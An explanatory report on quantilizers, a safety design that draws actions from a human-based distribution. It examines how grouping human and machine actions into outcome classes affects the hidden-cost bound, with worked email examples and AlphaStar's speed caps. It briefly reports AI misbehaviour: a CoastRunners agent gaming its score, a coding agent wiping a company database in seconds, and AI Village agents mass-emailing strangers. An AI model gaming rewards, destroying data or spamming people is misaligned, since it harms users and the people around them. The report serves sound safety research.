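# Coarse and fine outcome classes in human-imitating quantilizers

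## Quantilizers and the need to match human and machine actions

A quantilizer is an artificial agent that chooses at random among the higher-scoring actions in a distribution its designers trust, whereas a conventional agent takes the highest-scoring action. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, proposed the design in 2015. Taylor's paper, "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization", appears in *AI, Ethics, and Society*, the proceedings of a 2016 workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The trusted distribution is usually what people would do in the same position. Because a machine does not act the way people do, someone has to decide which machine actions count as the same as which human actions, and that decision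 determines what the machine is free to do.

The quantilizer design responds to a problem with maximization. Designers have to give an agent a utility function, a rule that scores its possible actions, and this function rarely includes everything they care about. MIRI's *New paper*, which announces Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that trades shares to make money without considering whether its trades crash the market. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a real case on a smaller scale, in which a program playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners ran up its score by circling one spot to hit the same boost repeatedly, without finishing the race. The hidden cost of an action, or κ, is the harm that the stated utility function leaves out. A maximizer ignores κ, and because extreme scores often come from strange actions, it can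 easily choose an action with a very large κ.

### The definition, with an example

The exact definition needs a set of actions, a base distribution D over them (the trusted one), a utility function U, and a number q greater than 0 and at most 1. Rank the actions from highest U to lowest, breaking ties arbitrarily. Then go down the list adding up their probabilities under D until the total first reaches q. The action at which that happens is the cut-off. Write S for the combined probability of everything above it. The quantilizer takes action a with probability Q(a):

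- Q(a) = D(a)/q if a ranks above the cut-off;
- Q(a) = 1 − S/q if a is the cut-off action;
- Q(a) = 0 if a ranks below it.

The middle case is a technical detail that handles the action whose probability falls partly on each side of the cutoff. At q = 1 the agent imitates D, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches choosing the best action that has nonzero probability under D.

Suppose somebody has to fill the seats at a public lecture. The table lists five ways people try to do this, how often they use each, a score for the seats filled, and the harm in annoyance and lost goodwill, which the agent never sees. The last column shows what the quantilizer does with q = 0.2.

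| Action | D | U | κ | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email a bought list of strangers | 0.02 | 10 | 30 | 0.10 |
| Ask a colleague to forward the invitation to a club | 0.08 | 8 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Email ten friends | 0.30 | 6 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Put up a poster | 0.40 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top two actions have a total probability of 0.10, and adding the email to friends brings the total past 0.2, so that email is the cut-off. The quantilizer chooses it with probability 1 − 0.10/0.2 = 0.50. On average, the quantilizer scores 7.2, compared with 3.84 for people and 10 for a maximizer. Its average hidden cost is 3.9, compared with 0.98 for people and 30 for the maximizer, which always writes to the strangers.

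### The cost bound and its conditions

Taylor proved that a quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the human average. The proof, in the form Carey gives it, begins with single actions and shows that Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every one of them. Above the cut-off the two sides are equal by definition, and below it Q(a) is zero. At the cut-off the running total has reached q, so S + D(a) ≥ q. Subtract S from both sides and divide by q, and the result is D(a)/q ≥ 1 − S/q, where the right-hand side is Q(a). Now multiply Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q by κ(a) and add up over all the actions:

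Σ Q(a)κ(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)κ(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the human average. For the lecture, the limit is 5 × 0.98 = 4.9. Its expected hidden cost is lower, at 3.9, because the quantilizer emails friends only five thirds as often as people do.

The bound is ten times the human average at q = 0.1, as MIRI notes, and a hundred times at q = 0.01, so the guarantee is useful only if that average is low. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, illustrates this with a large heap of apples, one of them rotten. If the heap holds a thousand apples and the rotten one looks best, a maximizer is certain to take it. The chance is one in a thousand for someone choosing at random from the whole heap, and one in a hundred for someone choosing at random from the best-looking tenth. *Embedded Agency* also says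 that whoever sets the acceptable level of risk may be tempted to keep raising it, because doing so seems to improve performance, possibly right up to a sudden failure.

The last step of the proof needs the hidden cost κ(a) to be at least 0 for every action, since multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. Without this condition, the bound can fail. Suppose posters do some good that the utility function leaves out, so that their κ is −1.5, while κ is still 30 for the email to strangers and 0 for everything else. The human average is then 0.02 × 30 − 0.40 × 1.5 = 0, so the formula would put the quantilizer's average at zero or below. It is actually 3, because the quantilizer emails strangers five times as often as humans do and never puts up posters. If both hidden effects were a thousand times larger, the human average would still be zero, but the quantilizer's would be 3,000.

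Carey likewise proves that if hidden effects can be good or bad without limit, only exact imitation of D has any guarantee. A weaker bound holds if no action does more than c of hidden good and the human average hidden cost is at most k. The quantilizer's average hidden cost is then at most k/q + (1 − q)c/q. With q = 0.2, this is 5k + 4c, or 6 in the poster case. In the reverse situation, where hidden harm is capped and hidden good is not, Carey shows that either plain maximization or plain imitation has the best guarantee, so an intermediate q gains nothing. The case for quantilizers is therefore strongest in tasks where hidden effects can do a lot of harm but little good.

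Taylor showed that no other strategy does better under those conditions. If an agent must keep its expected hidden cost within 1/q times the human average, whatever the hidden costs turn out to be, it cannot take any action more than 1/q times as often as people do, because that action might carry all of the cost. This limits the probability of each action a to D(a)/q. A quantilizer maximizes expected utility within these limits by giving the best action as much probability as allowed, then the next best, until the probabilities add up to 1. For the lecture, the limits are 0.10 for the email to strangers and 0.40 for the request to the colleague. The remaining half must go to actions no better than emailing friends, so no rule within those limits can score above 7.2.

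An action that people never take has a ceiling of zero. Carey states a companion result: any strategy that gives positive probability to an action with D(a) = 0 has no guarantee. If that action has hidden cost m and every other action has none, the human average is zero for every m, while the agent's expected hidden cost is m times its probability of taking the action. Since m can be arbitrarily large, even a one-in-a-million chance of taking the action removes any limit on the expected hidden cost.

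### Why people supply the base distribution

All of this depends on having a trustworthy D. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post on using learned models for this purpose, explains that nobody knows how to explicitly specify a distribution that designers could sample many times without ever getting a bad output. The natural alternative, according to the post, is to train a generative model on human actions. Such a model produces new samples that resemble its training data.

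People are also an attractive source because, in ordinary tasks, they respect many constraints they would never think to list, and those around them already live with any hidden harm they do. MIRI describes the resulting agent as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. It uses its utility function to find new ways of getting good results, but is safer and more predictable than a maximizer because it draws its actions from the human distribution. For instance, an agent tasked with curing cancer would be unlikely to reduce cancer rates by spreading some other fatal illness, however well that scored, so long as the strategy had very low probability under the base distribution.

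The construction is also fairly practical by now. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests training a language model or some other imitator of humans that one considers safe, drawing samples from it, scoring them with a reward model, and outputting only those that score above the chosen percentile. A learned imitator only approximates human behavior, and the guarantee doesn't cover any action it invents that people would never take.

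### One theorem, two sets of actions

The bound compares Q(a) with D(a) for the same a, so it applies only where humans and the machine choose from the same set of actions. Carey's experiments nearly meet this requirement, since people demonstrated the tasks in the same games and simulators that the software used. Most office work does not meet it. For example, a person emails ten friends by typing and clicking a button, while a program sends the same text to the same addresses through a programming interface, which lets one piece of software give commands to another. Physically, the two processes have very little in common until the message is sent.

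If the program's action is added to the lecture table as a sixth row, and nobody in the human record ever sent an invitation that way, its probability under D is zero. By the companion result, no guarantee then holds, even though the friends would receive the same invitation. The quantilizer also gives half of its probability to typing an email by hand, which the program cannot do because it has no hands. Human and machine actions can fail to match even without a difference in bodies. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* gives a case in which a human and an AI can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the AI cannot solve them the way the human does.

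When a language model answers a question, the actions available to it and to a person seem to be the same, since both produce text. But when the model's text is a command that runs other software, a person may need an afternoon of clicking to do the same thing, so we again have to decide which human actions correspond to the model's.

Roboticists have long known the same difficulty as the "correspondence problem". Dautenhahn and Nehaniv (2002) observed in *The Correspondence Problem* that nobody can judge one agent's behaviour to be a copy of another's without first identifying a mapping between the two. The problem persists in work on household robots that learn from human demonstrations, where *Hand2Robot* (2026) describes it as translating observed behaviour into actions with corresponding effects in a different body.

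### Equivalence relations and outcome classes

It makes sense to match human and machine actions by their effects, because the outward form of a command is a poor guide. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai et al., 2026) points out that two robots can receive the same instruction to move a hand by the same distance and still behave differently, since a different gripper changes how the robot makes contact with an object. The fix for the quantilizer is therefore to describe actions by their effects and to treat two actions as the same when their descriptions agree.

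Such a rule is called an equivalence relation. It must meet three conditions: every action counts as the same as itself; if a counts as the same as b, then b counts as the same as a; and if a counts as the same as b, and b as the same as c, then a counts as the same as c. "Worth the same amount" is an equivalence relation on coins. "Posted within an hour of each other" is not one on letters, because a letter posted at 9:50 is within an hour of letters posted at 9:00 and 10:40, but those two are more than an hour apart. Similarity also fails the third condition. Counting actions as the same when they share a fixed description of effects always meets all three, since two descriptions either agree or they don't.

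An equivalence relation partitions a set of actions into classes, with each action in exactly one class. When the set includes both human and machine actions and they are grouped by their described effects, the classes are called outcome classes. For example, the typed email and the one sent through the interface both belong to the class "ten friends receive this invitation". The human probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of the human actions in it, which is 0.30 for this class. A quantilizer can then draw a class, and the machine carries out one of its own actions from that class. A machine action is permitted if its class contains an action that humans take with nonzero probability.

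Comparing people with one another also requires outcome classes. Carey notes that as the number of possible actions approaches a continuum, each single action has probability zero. If the record of a typed email includes the timing of every keystroke to the microsecond, practically no two people have ever done the same thing, so a sum over exact actions is useless for comparing them.

One partition is finer than another, and the other coarser, if it splits some of the other's classes and merges none. A library that shelves its books by subject and language has a finer partition than one that shelves them by subject alone. Shelving by subject is neither finer nor coarser than shelving by size, because books on one subject can differ in size and books of one size can differ in subject. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn give everyday examples from imitation in *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*.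 If a demonstrator picks up a brush, the imitator might have to pick up that very brush or only one of the same type. If the demonstrator opens a container of chocolate by unwrapping the paper without tearing it, the imitator might have to do the same or only get the container open somehow. In each case, the looser requirement belongs to a coarser partition.

Neither answer is correct in general. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn stress that there is no absolute threshold between a match and a failure to match, and that the result depends on the observer's measure. *Metric-Based Imitation Learning Between Two Dissimilar Anthropomorphic Robotic Arms* (Ebner von Eschenbach, Manela and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two arms imitating a demonstrator. One matches the position of the demonstrator's hand perfectly but does not resemble the demonstrator when the directions of the links are taken into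 account. The other arm, which has only two links, is the better imitator by that second measure.

The wrong measure for matching human and machine actions makes a robot arm copy clumsily, but in a quantilizer the measure determines which actions the guarantee covers. In the finest partition, every action has its own class, so no machine action shares a class with a human one and the machine is allowed no actions. In the coarsest partition, there is a single class, to which human behaviour gives probability 1, so the machine may do anything. Usable descriptions lie between these extremes. "Invites people to the lecture by email" covers both a note to ten friends and a message to ten thousand strangers. Adding the number of recipients to the description puts these in different classes. Adding the route by which the message entered the network leaves the program's note to ten friends without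 a human counterpart, even though the friends could not tell the difference. The level of detail in the description therefore affects both how much of human behaviour has a machine counterpart (the matched share) and how much more the machine's way of reaching an outcome costs than the human way (the cost ratio).

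## How a partition decides what the machine may do

Suppose a university department gives a machine the job of publicising a seminar by email. All the figures here are invented. When people do the job, they send no emails 20% of the time, 5 emails 60% of the time, 50 emails 18% of the time and 500 emails 2% of the time, for an average of 22. The utility function rewards filled seats, so it rises with the number of emails. It leaves out the recipients' annoyance, a hidden harm of one unit per email, whoever sends it. The average hidden harm when people do the job is therefore also 22. The machine can send any number of emails up to 10,000 and, for simplicity, can do nothing else.

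People type emails and the machine uses a programming interface, so the designers have to match human actions to machine actions by outcome. The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose some features of an action's outcome, and describe every human and machine action by those features. Actions with the same description form a class.
2. For each class c, add up the probabilities under D of the human actions in it. Call the total p(c).
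3. Drop every class that contains no machine action. The human probability that remains is the matched share, m. Divide each remaining p(c) by m, so that the probabilities add up to 1 again.
4. Rank the remaining classes by utility and draw one from the top fraction q, just as a quantilizer draws an action.
5. Let the selection rule pick one of the machine's own actions in that class.

If the description is the exact number of emails, the four classes that people use have probabilities 0.20, 0.60, 0.18 and 0.02. The machine can send each of these numbers, so m = 1 and no human behaviour is lost. With q = 0.1, the machine draws the 500-email class with probability 0.02/0.1 = 0.2. The 50-email class is the cut-off and gets the remaining 0.8. On average the machine sends 0.2 × 500 + 0.8 × 50 = 140 emails. The machine could also send 10,000 emails, so that number has its own class, but p(c) is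 zero for that class and the machine never draws it.

### Grouping the actions

Language model researchers already do something very close to steps 1 and 2. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measure how confident a model is in the meaning of its answer. A model asked for the capital of France may answer "Paris" or give a full sentence, so the probability of any single string reveals little about that confidence. The researchers therefore assign every possible answer to a class and add up the probabilities of all the strings in each class. In practice, they sample many answers and have a second model reduce each one to a short standard form. Their definitions work for any grouping, but a model whose confidence matches its accuracy under one grouping may not match it under another.

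*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) points out that grouping by meaning can introduce its own errors. In a quantilizer, such an error can accidentally permit an action. If the labeling software classifies a message to 10,000 strangers as "50 emails", the machine may send it.

A class for leftover outcomes is sensible in measurement but risky in a quantilizer. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) sorts a model's phrases into states such as "urgent" and "routine", and puts irrelevant or ambiguous phrases in a separate state. If a quantilizer had a similar "other" class, a single human action that fits no description would give that class positive probability, and every machine action that fits no description would be permitted. It is safer to put each such machine action in its own class, where the human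 probability is zero.

### Classes the machine cannot reach

Step 3 deals with outcomes that people produce and the machine can't. *Imitation With ALICE* (Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, 2002) describes an example on a simulated chessboard, where one piece tries to copy another. When a queen moves three squares east, a bishop that starts from the same square cannot reach the queen's final square, because that square is the other colour and a bishop always stays on one colour. Their program sends the bishop to a neighbouring square. A quantilizer whose classes record the exact final square has to drop the queen's move instead, because the neighbouring square belongs to another class and the bishop may go there only if the demonstrator sometimes does.

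The demonstrators could also change what they do. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Paul Christiano imagines a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star that the machine cannot learn to collect. He proposes that the player stop collecting stars and look for a way to score well that the machine can also manage. For a quantilizer, this would raise m by changing D. It would also change the human average hidden cost, so designers would need to check that the new way of playing is as harmless as the old one.

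### Why drawing a class is not enough

A class usually contains several machine actions, which may have different consequences. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives a small example with four quantities, in which X₁ influences Y₁ and Y₂ influences X₂. Someone can raise the average of the two X's by raising X₁, which also affects the average of the Y's, or by raising X₂, which does not. The instruction "raise the average of X" therefore leaves open which action to take, and so does "send some email".

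*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2015) defines acting on a class as setting the fine details to any value in that class, without specifying which one. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) describes a standard way to specify it, a "representative selector" that assigns one concrete action to each abstract one. A quantilizer's selection rule serves the same purpose, although it may select at random.

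### The cost bound for classes

Taylor's theorem covers single actions that both humans and the machine can take. The extension to outcome classes below is this report's own application of the theorem.

Let κH(c) be the average hidden cost of the human actions in class c, weighted by how often people take each one. Let κM(c) be the average hidden cost of the machine actions that the selection rule picks in that class. The cost ratio L is the largest value of κM(c)/κH(c) over the classes that people use and the machine can reach. If both averages are zero in a class, its ratio counts as 1. If only the human average is zero, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee.

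Step 4 is ordinary quantilization over classes with probabilities p(c)/m, so the machine draws class c with a probability Q(c) of at most p(c)/(qm). By the definition of L, κM(c) is at most L · κH(c) in every remaining class. Putting the two together gives

expected hidden cost = Σ Q(c)κM(c) ≤ L · Σ Q(c)κH(c) ≤ (L/(qm)) · Σ p(c)κH(c)

where the sums run over the remaining classes. The last sum is the part of the human average that comes from behaviour the machine can match. Hidden costs are never negative, so this part is no larger than the whole, and therefore

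expected hidden cost ≤ L/(q·m) × the human average.

In the seminar example with exact numbers, L = 1 and m = 1, so the limit is 10 × 22 = 220, and the machine's 140 is within it.

Designers choose the factor 1/q deliberately, to get better performance than people achieve. The other two factors come from the matching. With q = 0.1, the limit starts at ten times the human average, and a matched share of one half and a cost ratio of 2 each double it, bringing it to forty times. MIRI warned in 2015 that quantilization depends strongly on how designers specify the base distribution. For a machine that cannot act as humans do, the partition is part of that specification.

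Rosas divides error in a comparable way for agents that learn in a simplified version of their task. One part comes from imperfect learning within the simplified task, and the other comes from the simplification itself. Rosas recommends a finer description once the learning error has shrunk to the size of the simplification error. Rosas's method measures the simplification error from how actions affect rewards and later states. Designers of a quantilizer have no such measure of L, because L depends on costs that they left out of the utility function.

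The formula also assumes that the designers know p(c), but Carey notes that in practice a quantilizer has only samples from D. Suppose the department has watched people publicise fifty seminars, and the true probability of sending 500 emails is 2%. There is about a 26% chance that at least two of the fifty involved 500 emails, which would put the estimate at 4% or more. With an estimate of 4%, the machine sends 500 emails four times in ten and averages 230, slightly over the limit of 220. A quantilizer puts much of its probability on rare, high-scoring classes, and a small sample is least reliable for those classes.

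### Two classes, "some email" and "no email"

Now suppose the designers describe each action only by whether it involves any email. People send some email 80% of the time, and the machine can do the same, so m is still 1. The top tenth of the distribution lies entirely inside "some email", so the machine draws that class every time. It may then send any number of emails from 1 to 10,000. If the selection rule picks the action with the highest utility, the machine sends 10,000.

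The theorem still holds, but it offers almost no protection. People who send some email send 22/0.8 = 27.5 on average, so L = 10,000/27.5, or about 364, and the limit on the expected hidden cost is 80,000. The human record sets no upper limit on L. If the department upgrades the machine so that it can send a million emails, L rises a hundredfold, even though human behavior, q and m are unchanged. In a class this wide, L also depends heavily on the selection rule. A rule that reproduced the human mix of 5, 50 and 500 emails would bring L back to 1.

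A coarse class can also undo one of the advantages that MIRI sees in quantilizers. An agent that only wants a good enough result might build a maximizer to get it, whereas a quantilizer would avoid this if delegating to a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution. But people often delegate publicity to assistants. If the partition has a class called "gets someone else to do it" that covers software as well as people, then delegating to a maximizer falls in the same class as delegating to an assistant.

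Classifying outcomes by the exact number of emails sent is also coarse, because it ignores everything else the machine does. It works in the example only because the machine can do nothing but send emails. If the machine could also make telephone calls, one that rang 10,000 people and sent no emails would belong to the class "0 emails". The people in that class do no harm, so the class's cost ratio would be infinite.

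### When the cost ratio is 1

If all the actions in each class have the same hidden cost, κM(c) equals κH(c) in every class, whichever actions the selection rule picks. Then L = 1 and the limit is 1/(q·m) times the human average. The exact-number classes meet this condition because each email adds one unit of hidden cost, whether a person or the machine sends it.

Medical researchers rely on a similar condition, called consistency, when they estimate the effect of an exposure. According to *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, the people they study can have had different versions of the exposure, as long as the differences do not meaningfully change its effect. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* notes that when this condition fails, researchers are in effect comparing different treatments under one label. *Formulating causal questions and principled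 statistical answers* gives the example of "starting breastfeeding", which covers mothers who stop early and mothers who continue for three months, with or without supplements. These versions may well lead to different infant weights. The usual remedy is to define the treatment more precisely, which for a quantilizer corresponds to using a finer partition.

The condition on a quantilizer is easier to meet in one way, because the members of a class need to agree only in hidden cost. Two invitations can differ in wording and arrival time if they annoy people equally. It is even enough for the human and machine averages of hidden cost to match within each class, and if the machine's average is lower in every class, L is below 1.

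Chalupka and colleagues show how to partition inputs by their effects when experiments are possible. They put two inputs in the same class exactly when both give the same probabilities for every possible output. In their simulation, images with horizontal or vertical bars stimulated a population of 100 artificial neurons. A horizontal bar set off a pulse in half of them 80% of the time, and a vertical bar set off a rhythm equally often. From 10,000 images, their algorithm recovered the four classes that differed in their effects (horizontal only, vertical only, both or neither), regardless of where the bars were. This is the coarsest partition that keeps all the information about effects.

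Classes built this way guarantee L = 1 if hidden cost depends only on the outputs that the experimenters record. This is a strong assumption, because a harm that nobody thought to include in the utility function may also go unrecorded. Recording everything would not solve the problem, since details such as keystroke timing would again put the machine's email and the typed one in different classes.

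### What happens when classes split

*Online Abstraction with MDP Homomorphisms for Deep Learning* (2018) defines a finer partition as one whose classes each lie inside some class of the coarser partition. This definition is convenient for proofs, and two results follow from it almost immediately.

A finer partition never permits an action that the coarser one forbids. Suppose the finer partition permits machine action a. Then a shares a fine class with some action h that people take with positive probability. This fine class lies inside a coarse class, so a and h also share the coarse class, and the coarser partition permits a too.

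Refining the partition never raises the matched share either. If a human action has a machine counterpart in its fine class, it has the same counterpart in the coarse class that contains it. The coarser partition therefore matches all the human behaviour that the finer one does, so the total probability of matched behaviour cannot be greater under the finer partition.

Alissandrakis and colleagues describe a chess piece's journey at three levels of detail: where it ends up, which squares it lands on along the way, and which squares it passes over as well. Suppose a queen moves four squares along a diagonal. A knight can reach the same final square in four jumps, so the two journeys match if only the end point counts. If the description includes every square on the way, the knight can't match the queen's journey, because its first jump takes it off the diagonal.

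The cost ratio follows no such rule. Suppose people publicise a seminar by emailing colleagues half the time, at a hidden cost of 1, and by calling them the other half, at a hidden cost of 3 because calls interrupt work. The machine's emails cost 3 because they look like spam, while its calls cost only 1 because it makes them during breaks. If both methods fall in one class called "contacts colleagues" and the selection rule picks each method half the time, the human and machine costs both average 2, so L = 1. Splitting the class by method gives ratios of 3 for emails and 1/3 for calls, so L rises to 3 while m remains 1.

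The actual harm can rise along with the ratio. If emails score higher and q = 0.5, the machine with separate classes always sends emails, causing a hidden harm of 3. With a single class, the average harm would be 2. Separating the classes also raises the limit on harm from 4 to 12.

Splitting a class can lower L only if the machine divides its choices among the parts of the class in different proportions from people. If the proportions are the same, the machine's cost and the human cost for the whole class are averages over its parts with identical weights. A machine that costs at most three times as much as people in every part then costs at most three times as much overall, so the ratio for the whole class is never above the largest ratio among its parts. Splitting the class "some email" by number of emails lowers L from 364 to 1 because all the machine's choices in that class were to send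 10,000 emails, which people never do. When the machine already does each kind of thing about as often as people do, a finer description corrects little, and it may reveal that one kind is much more harmful when the machine does it than when people do.

### Adding typing pace to the description

Finally, suppose the designers record both the number of emails and the pace of typing, and the machine cannot slow down to a human pace. Then none of its emails has a human counterpart. The only human class it can still match is "no email", which involves no typing, so m falls to 0.2. Dividing by m gives this class probability 1, so the machine never publicises the seminar. The table compares the three partitions, from coarsest to finest, with a selection rule that picks the highest-scoring action.

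| Classes record | Permitted numbers of emails | m | L | Average sent | Limit on hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether there is any email | 0 to 10,000 | 1 | 364 | 10,000 | 80,000 |
| Exact number | 0, 5, 50, 500 | 1 | 1 | 140 | 220 |
| Exact number and typing pace | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 1,100 |

The limit in the last row looks far too high for a machine that does nothing. This is because the formula includes the whole average human cost, even though all of that cost comes from emails the machine cannot match. The sharper version of the bound counts only the cost in the matched classes and gives a limit of zero.

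A finer partition can also make the machine do more harm, even when L stays at 1. Suppose instead that people who send 500 emails always use a mail-merge program, which sends one text to a whole list at a speed the machine can match. If the description includes typing pace, the machine can still produce only the "500 emails" and "no email" classes, so m = 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22. Dividing by m raises the probability of the 500-email class from 0.02 to about 0.09, which is most of the top tenth. The machine now sends 500 emails about 91% of the time, for an average of about 455, compared with 140 under the coarser partition by number alone. The finer partition permits fewer actions, but one of those it rules out is the moderate choice of sending 50 emails.

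Designers can prevent this by drawing from the top q/m of the remaining classes instead of the top q. The matched share m then cancels out of the formula, and the limit returns to L/q times the human average. In the mail-merge case, q/m is about 0.45, and the machine sends 500 emails 20% of the time and none otherwise, for an average of 100. This works only while m is at least q, because q/m cannot exceed 1.

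*Against mimicry* describes a case with a much smaller matched share. A person stacks some blocks in about three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. The other 5% of the time, the pile collapses. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the same blocks, but it can knock them over almost exactly as a person does. If the classes record how long the task takes, m is 0.05 and the robot can only fail, every time. No value of q allows it to stack the blocks slowly, because people never stack them that slowly.

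## What coarse classes overlook: speed, scale, side effects and leaked information

Any description short enough to use leaves out most of what an action involves. In the seminar example, the description covered whether an action involved email but not how many emails were sent, so the machine was free to send 10,000. Short descriptions tend to omit four features in which machines and people differ greatly: how fast an action happens, how many people or things it affects, what it damages along the way, and what it reveals to an observer.

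Omitting a feature such as an invitation's typeface from the class definitions is usually harmless, because the cost ratio L rises only if hidden cost varies with the feature inside a class and the machine's values for that feature differ from people's. When hidden cost is proportional to the omitted quantity, the cost ratio of a class is the machine's average for that quantity divided by the human average.

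Human demonstrations offer little protection against actions that people are too slow to perform. They steer the cancer-curing agent away from spreading another illness because people could do that and almost never do. But people who type invitations by hand can't send a thousand a minute, so their demonstrations don't show whether they would avoid doing so if they could. If the description omits speed, sending invitations that fast falls into the same class as sending them slowly, and the machine may do it because people often send them slowly.

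### Speed

The class "deletes the old files" covers both a person clicking through a folder and a script that empties it. The person's slowness is a safeguard. If a colleague notices a mistake after t seconds and the agent performs r actions per second, r × t actions happen before anyone can intervene. A person who deletes one file every five seconds loses 12 files if the colleague notices after a minute. A script that deletes 100 files a second loses 6,000 in that time. If every lost file does equal hidden harm, L is 500. With q = 0.1 and all human behaviour matched, the limit on hidden harm rises from 10 to 5,000 times the human average.

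Sometimes an AI agent acts too fast for anyone to intervene. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that the coding agent Cursor erased a company's database in nine seconds.

Designers might therefore add speed to the description, for instance as actions per minute. But a machine can match a human's rate with very different actions, as happened in a well-known case from 2018 and 2019.

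StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players build bases, gather resources and fight battles in real time. Players measure speed in actions per minute (APM). In December 2018 AlphaStar, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the professional players Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each. According to DeepMind's announcement the following month, *AlphaStar* (2019), the program first learned to imitate recorded human games and then improved by playing against other versions of itself. DeepMind capped its speed at 600 APM over any five seconds and 300 APM over any full minute, limits it based on human play.

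AlphaStar is relevant because its designers tried to hold it to human speed, and described human speed by counting actions. It is not a quantilizer, because its second stage of training rewarded winning and did not limit it to taking any action at most 1/q times as often as people do.

By that description, AlphaStar was slower than its opponents, averaging 277 actions per minute over the matches, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. DeepMind attributed the lower rate partly to AlphaStar's training on human games, and concluded that it had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking or reactions.

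Many StarCraft players disagreed. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019), an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, examines which actions made up the totals. The table shows the second game against MaNa.

| | AlphaStar | MaNa |
|---|---|---|
| Average APM | 180 | 270 |
| Highest APM over five seconds | 495 | 615 |
| What the peak consisted of | Precise commands in battle | Mostly switching between selections |

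MaNa hit his peak early in the game by switching between his workers and the building that produces them, usually without giving either an order. Korzekwa suggests MaNa may have been warming up his fingers. AlphaStar hit its peak in the battle that probably decided the game. It moved its units into MaNa's base while keeping them bunched together, concentrated its fire on his most vulnerable units, and lifted others off the ground to disable them.

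Redundant key presses can greatly inflate a player's actions per minute (APM) without changing how well they play. Korzekwa played two games against the built-in computer opponent, averaging 50 APM when playing normally and 130 with needless clicks added, and did about equally well in both.

A fairer comparison would look only at combat. Korzekwa examined roughly ten five-second stretches, including the fastest, in each of 15 games between professionals and in the five games between AlphaStar and MaNa. The professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat. In combat they usually peaked at 200 to 350, and Korzekwa could not confidently identify anyone who exceeded 400 to 450 without counting redundant clicks or orders to the base. One professional won a game with a combat peak of 215. AlphaStar averaged more than 400 over five seconds of combat 14 times, with perfect accuracy and no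 redundant clicks, and it peaked at almost 500 or more in every game it won against MaNa.

Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but that this was harder to show than many critics assumed. The analysis relied on one person's judgement of when players were mainly fighting, and the software that measured APM seemed to time events a few seconds off. But five days after the announcement, DeepMind supported the critics' central point by adding a correction that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of both players. AlphaStar's lower average APM is therefore weak evidence that speed did not matter.

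The program also had an advantage that counting its actions would not reveal. In the ten games it won, it could observe every visible unit on the map at once, while a human player has to move a camera around. A version with a camera lost its only exhibition game, against MaNa in January 2019. That loss is hard to interpret because this version had trained for only seven days, and in DeepMind's internal ratings, agents with a camera were almost as strong as those without.

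Suppose a partition put all play that averages under 300 APM and peaks under 620 into one class. That class would contain both players' performances in the second game, so it would group 500 accurate battle commands a minute with 600 idle key presses. The game needed no rule against 500 accurate commands a minute, because human hands cannot issue them that fast.

DeepMind changed the limits before it let AlphaStar play anonymously on the game's European server in July 2019. DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (2019) describes a camera view and a stricter cap of 22 actions in any five seconds, set in collaboration with TLO. One such action, made up of selecting a unit, giving it an order and choosing a target, can register as up to three on the game's own counter, so even a simple count depends on what counts as one action. In the games that Korzekwa checked, the new version peaked at about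 380 APM, and that peak came outside combat.

TLO judged that the new version's control was excellent but within what a human could theoretically achieve. However, Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that players who watched replays of the anonymous accounts noticed actions that would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, for a person.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reports that the later version of AlphaStar kept some superhuman abilities. For example, it could select any set of units anywhere on the map, which people can do less flexibly. The researchers say that it did not seem to exploit these abilities, and they credit its training on human play, which continued to penalise it for departing from what human players would do. This supports imitation,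 but it depends on a detailed comparison. The human recordings used the same format as AlphaStar's own commands, so the penalty could apply to exactly which units a command selected. A quantilizer that draws from coarse classes has no such comparison to restrain it within a class.

Vinyals and colleagues also tested different caps in a simplified setup with one map and one pairing of factions. Lowering the cap made the agent significantly weaker. To their surprise, raising it also made the agent weaker, possibly because it spent more effort refining its control of units and less learning varied strategies.

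### Scale

Few people would think to forbid a machine from writing a thank-you note. AI Village, a project of the nonprofit Sage, gives AI agents their own computers and email accounts and lets them pursue a goal largely unsupervised. On 22 December 2025 the organisers asked ten agents to perform as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act would count only if its recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails to developers and educators (AI Digest, *Do random acts of kindness!*, 2025). A day-by-day summary on the same page, written by a language model and possibly containing errors, gives a total of 157 acts by Christmas Day and mentions one confirmed positive response.

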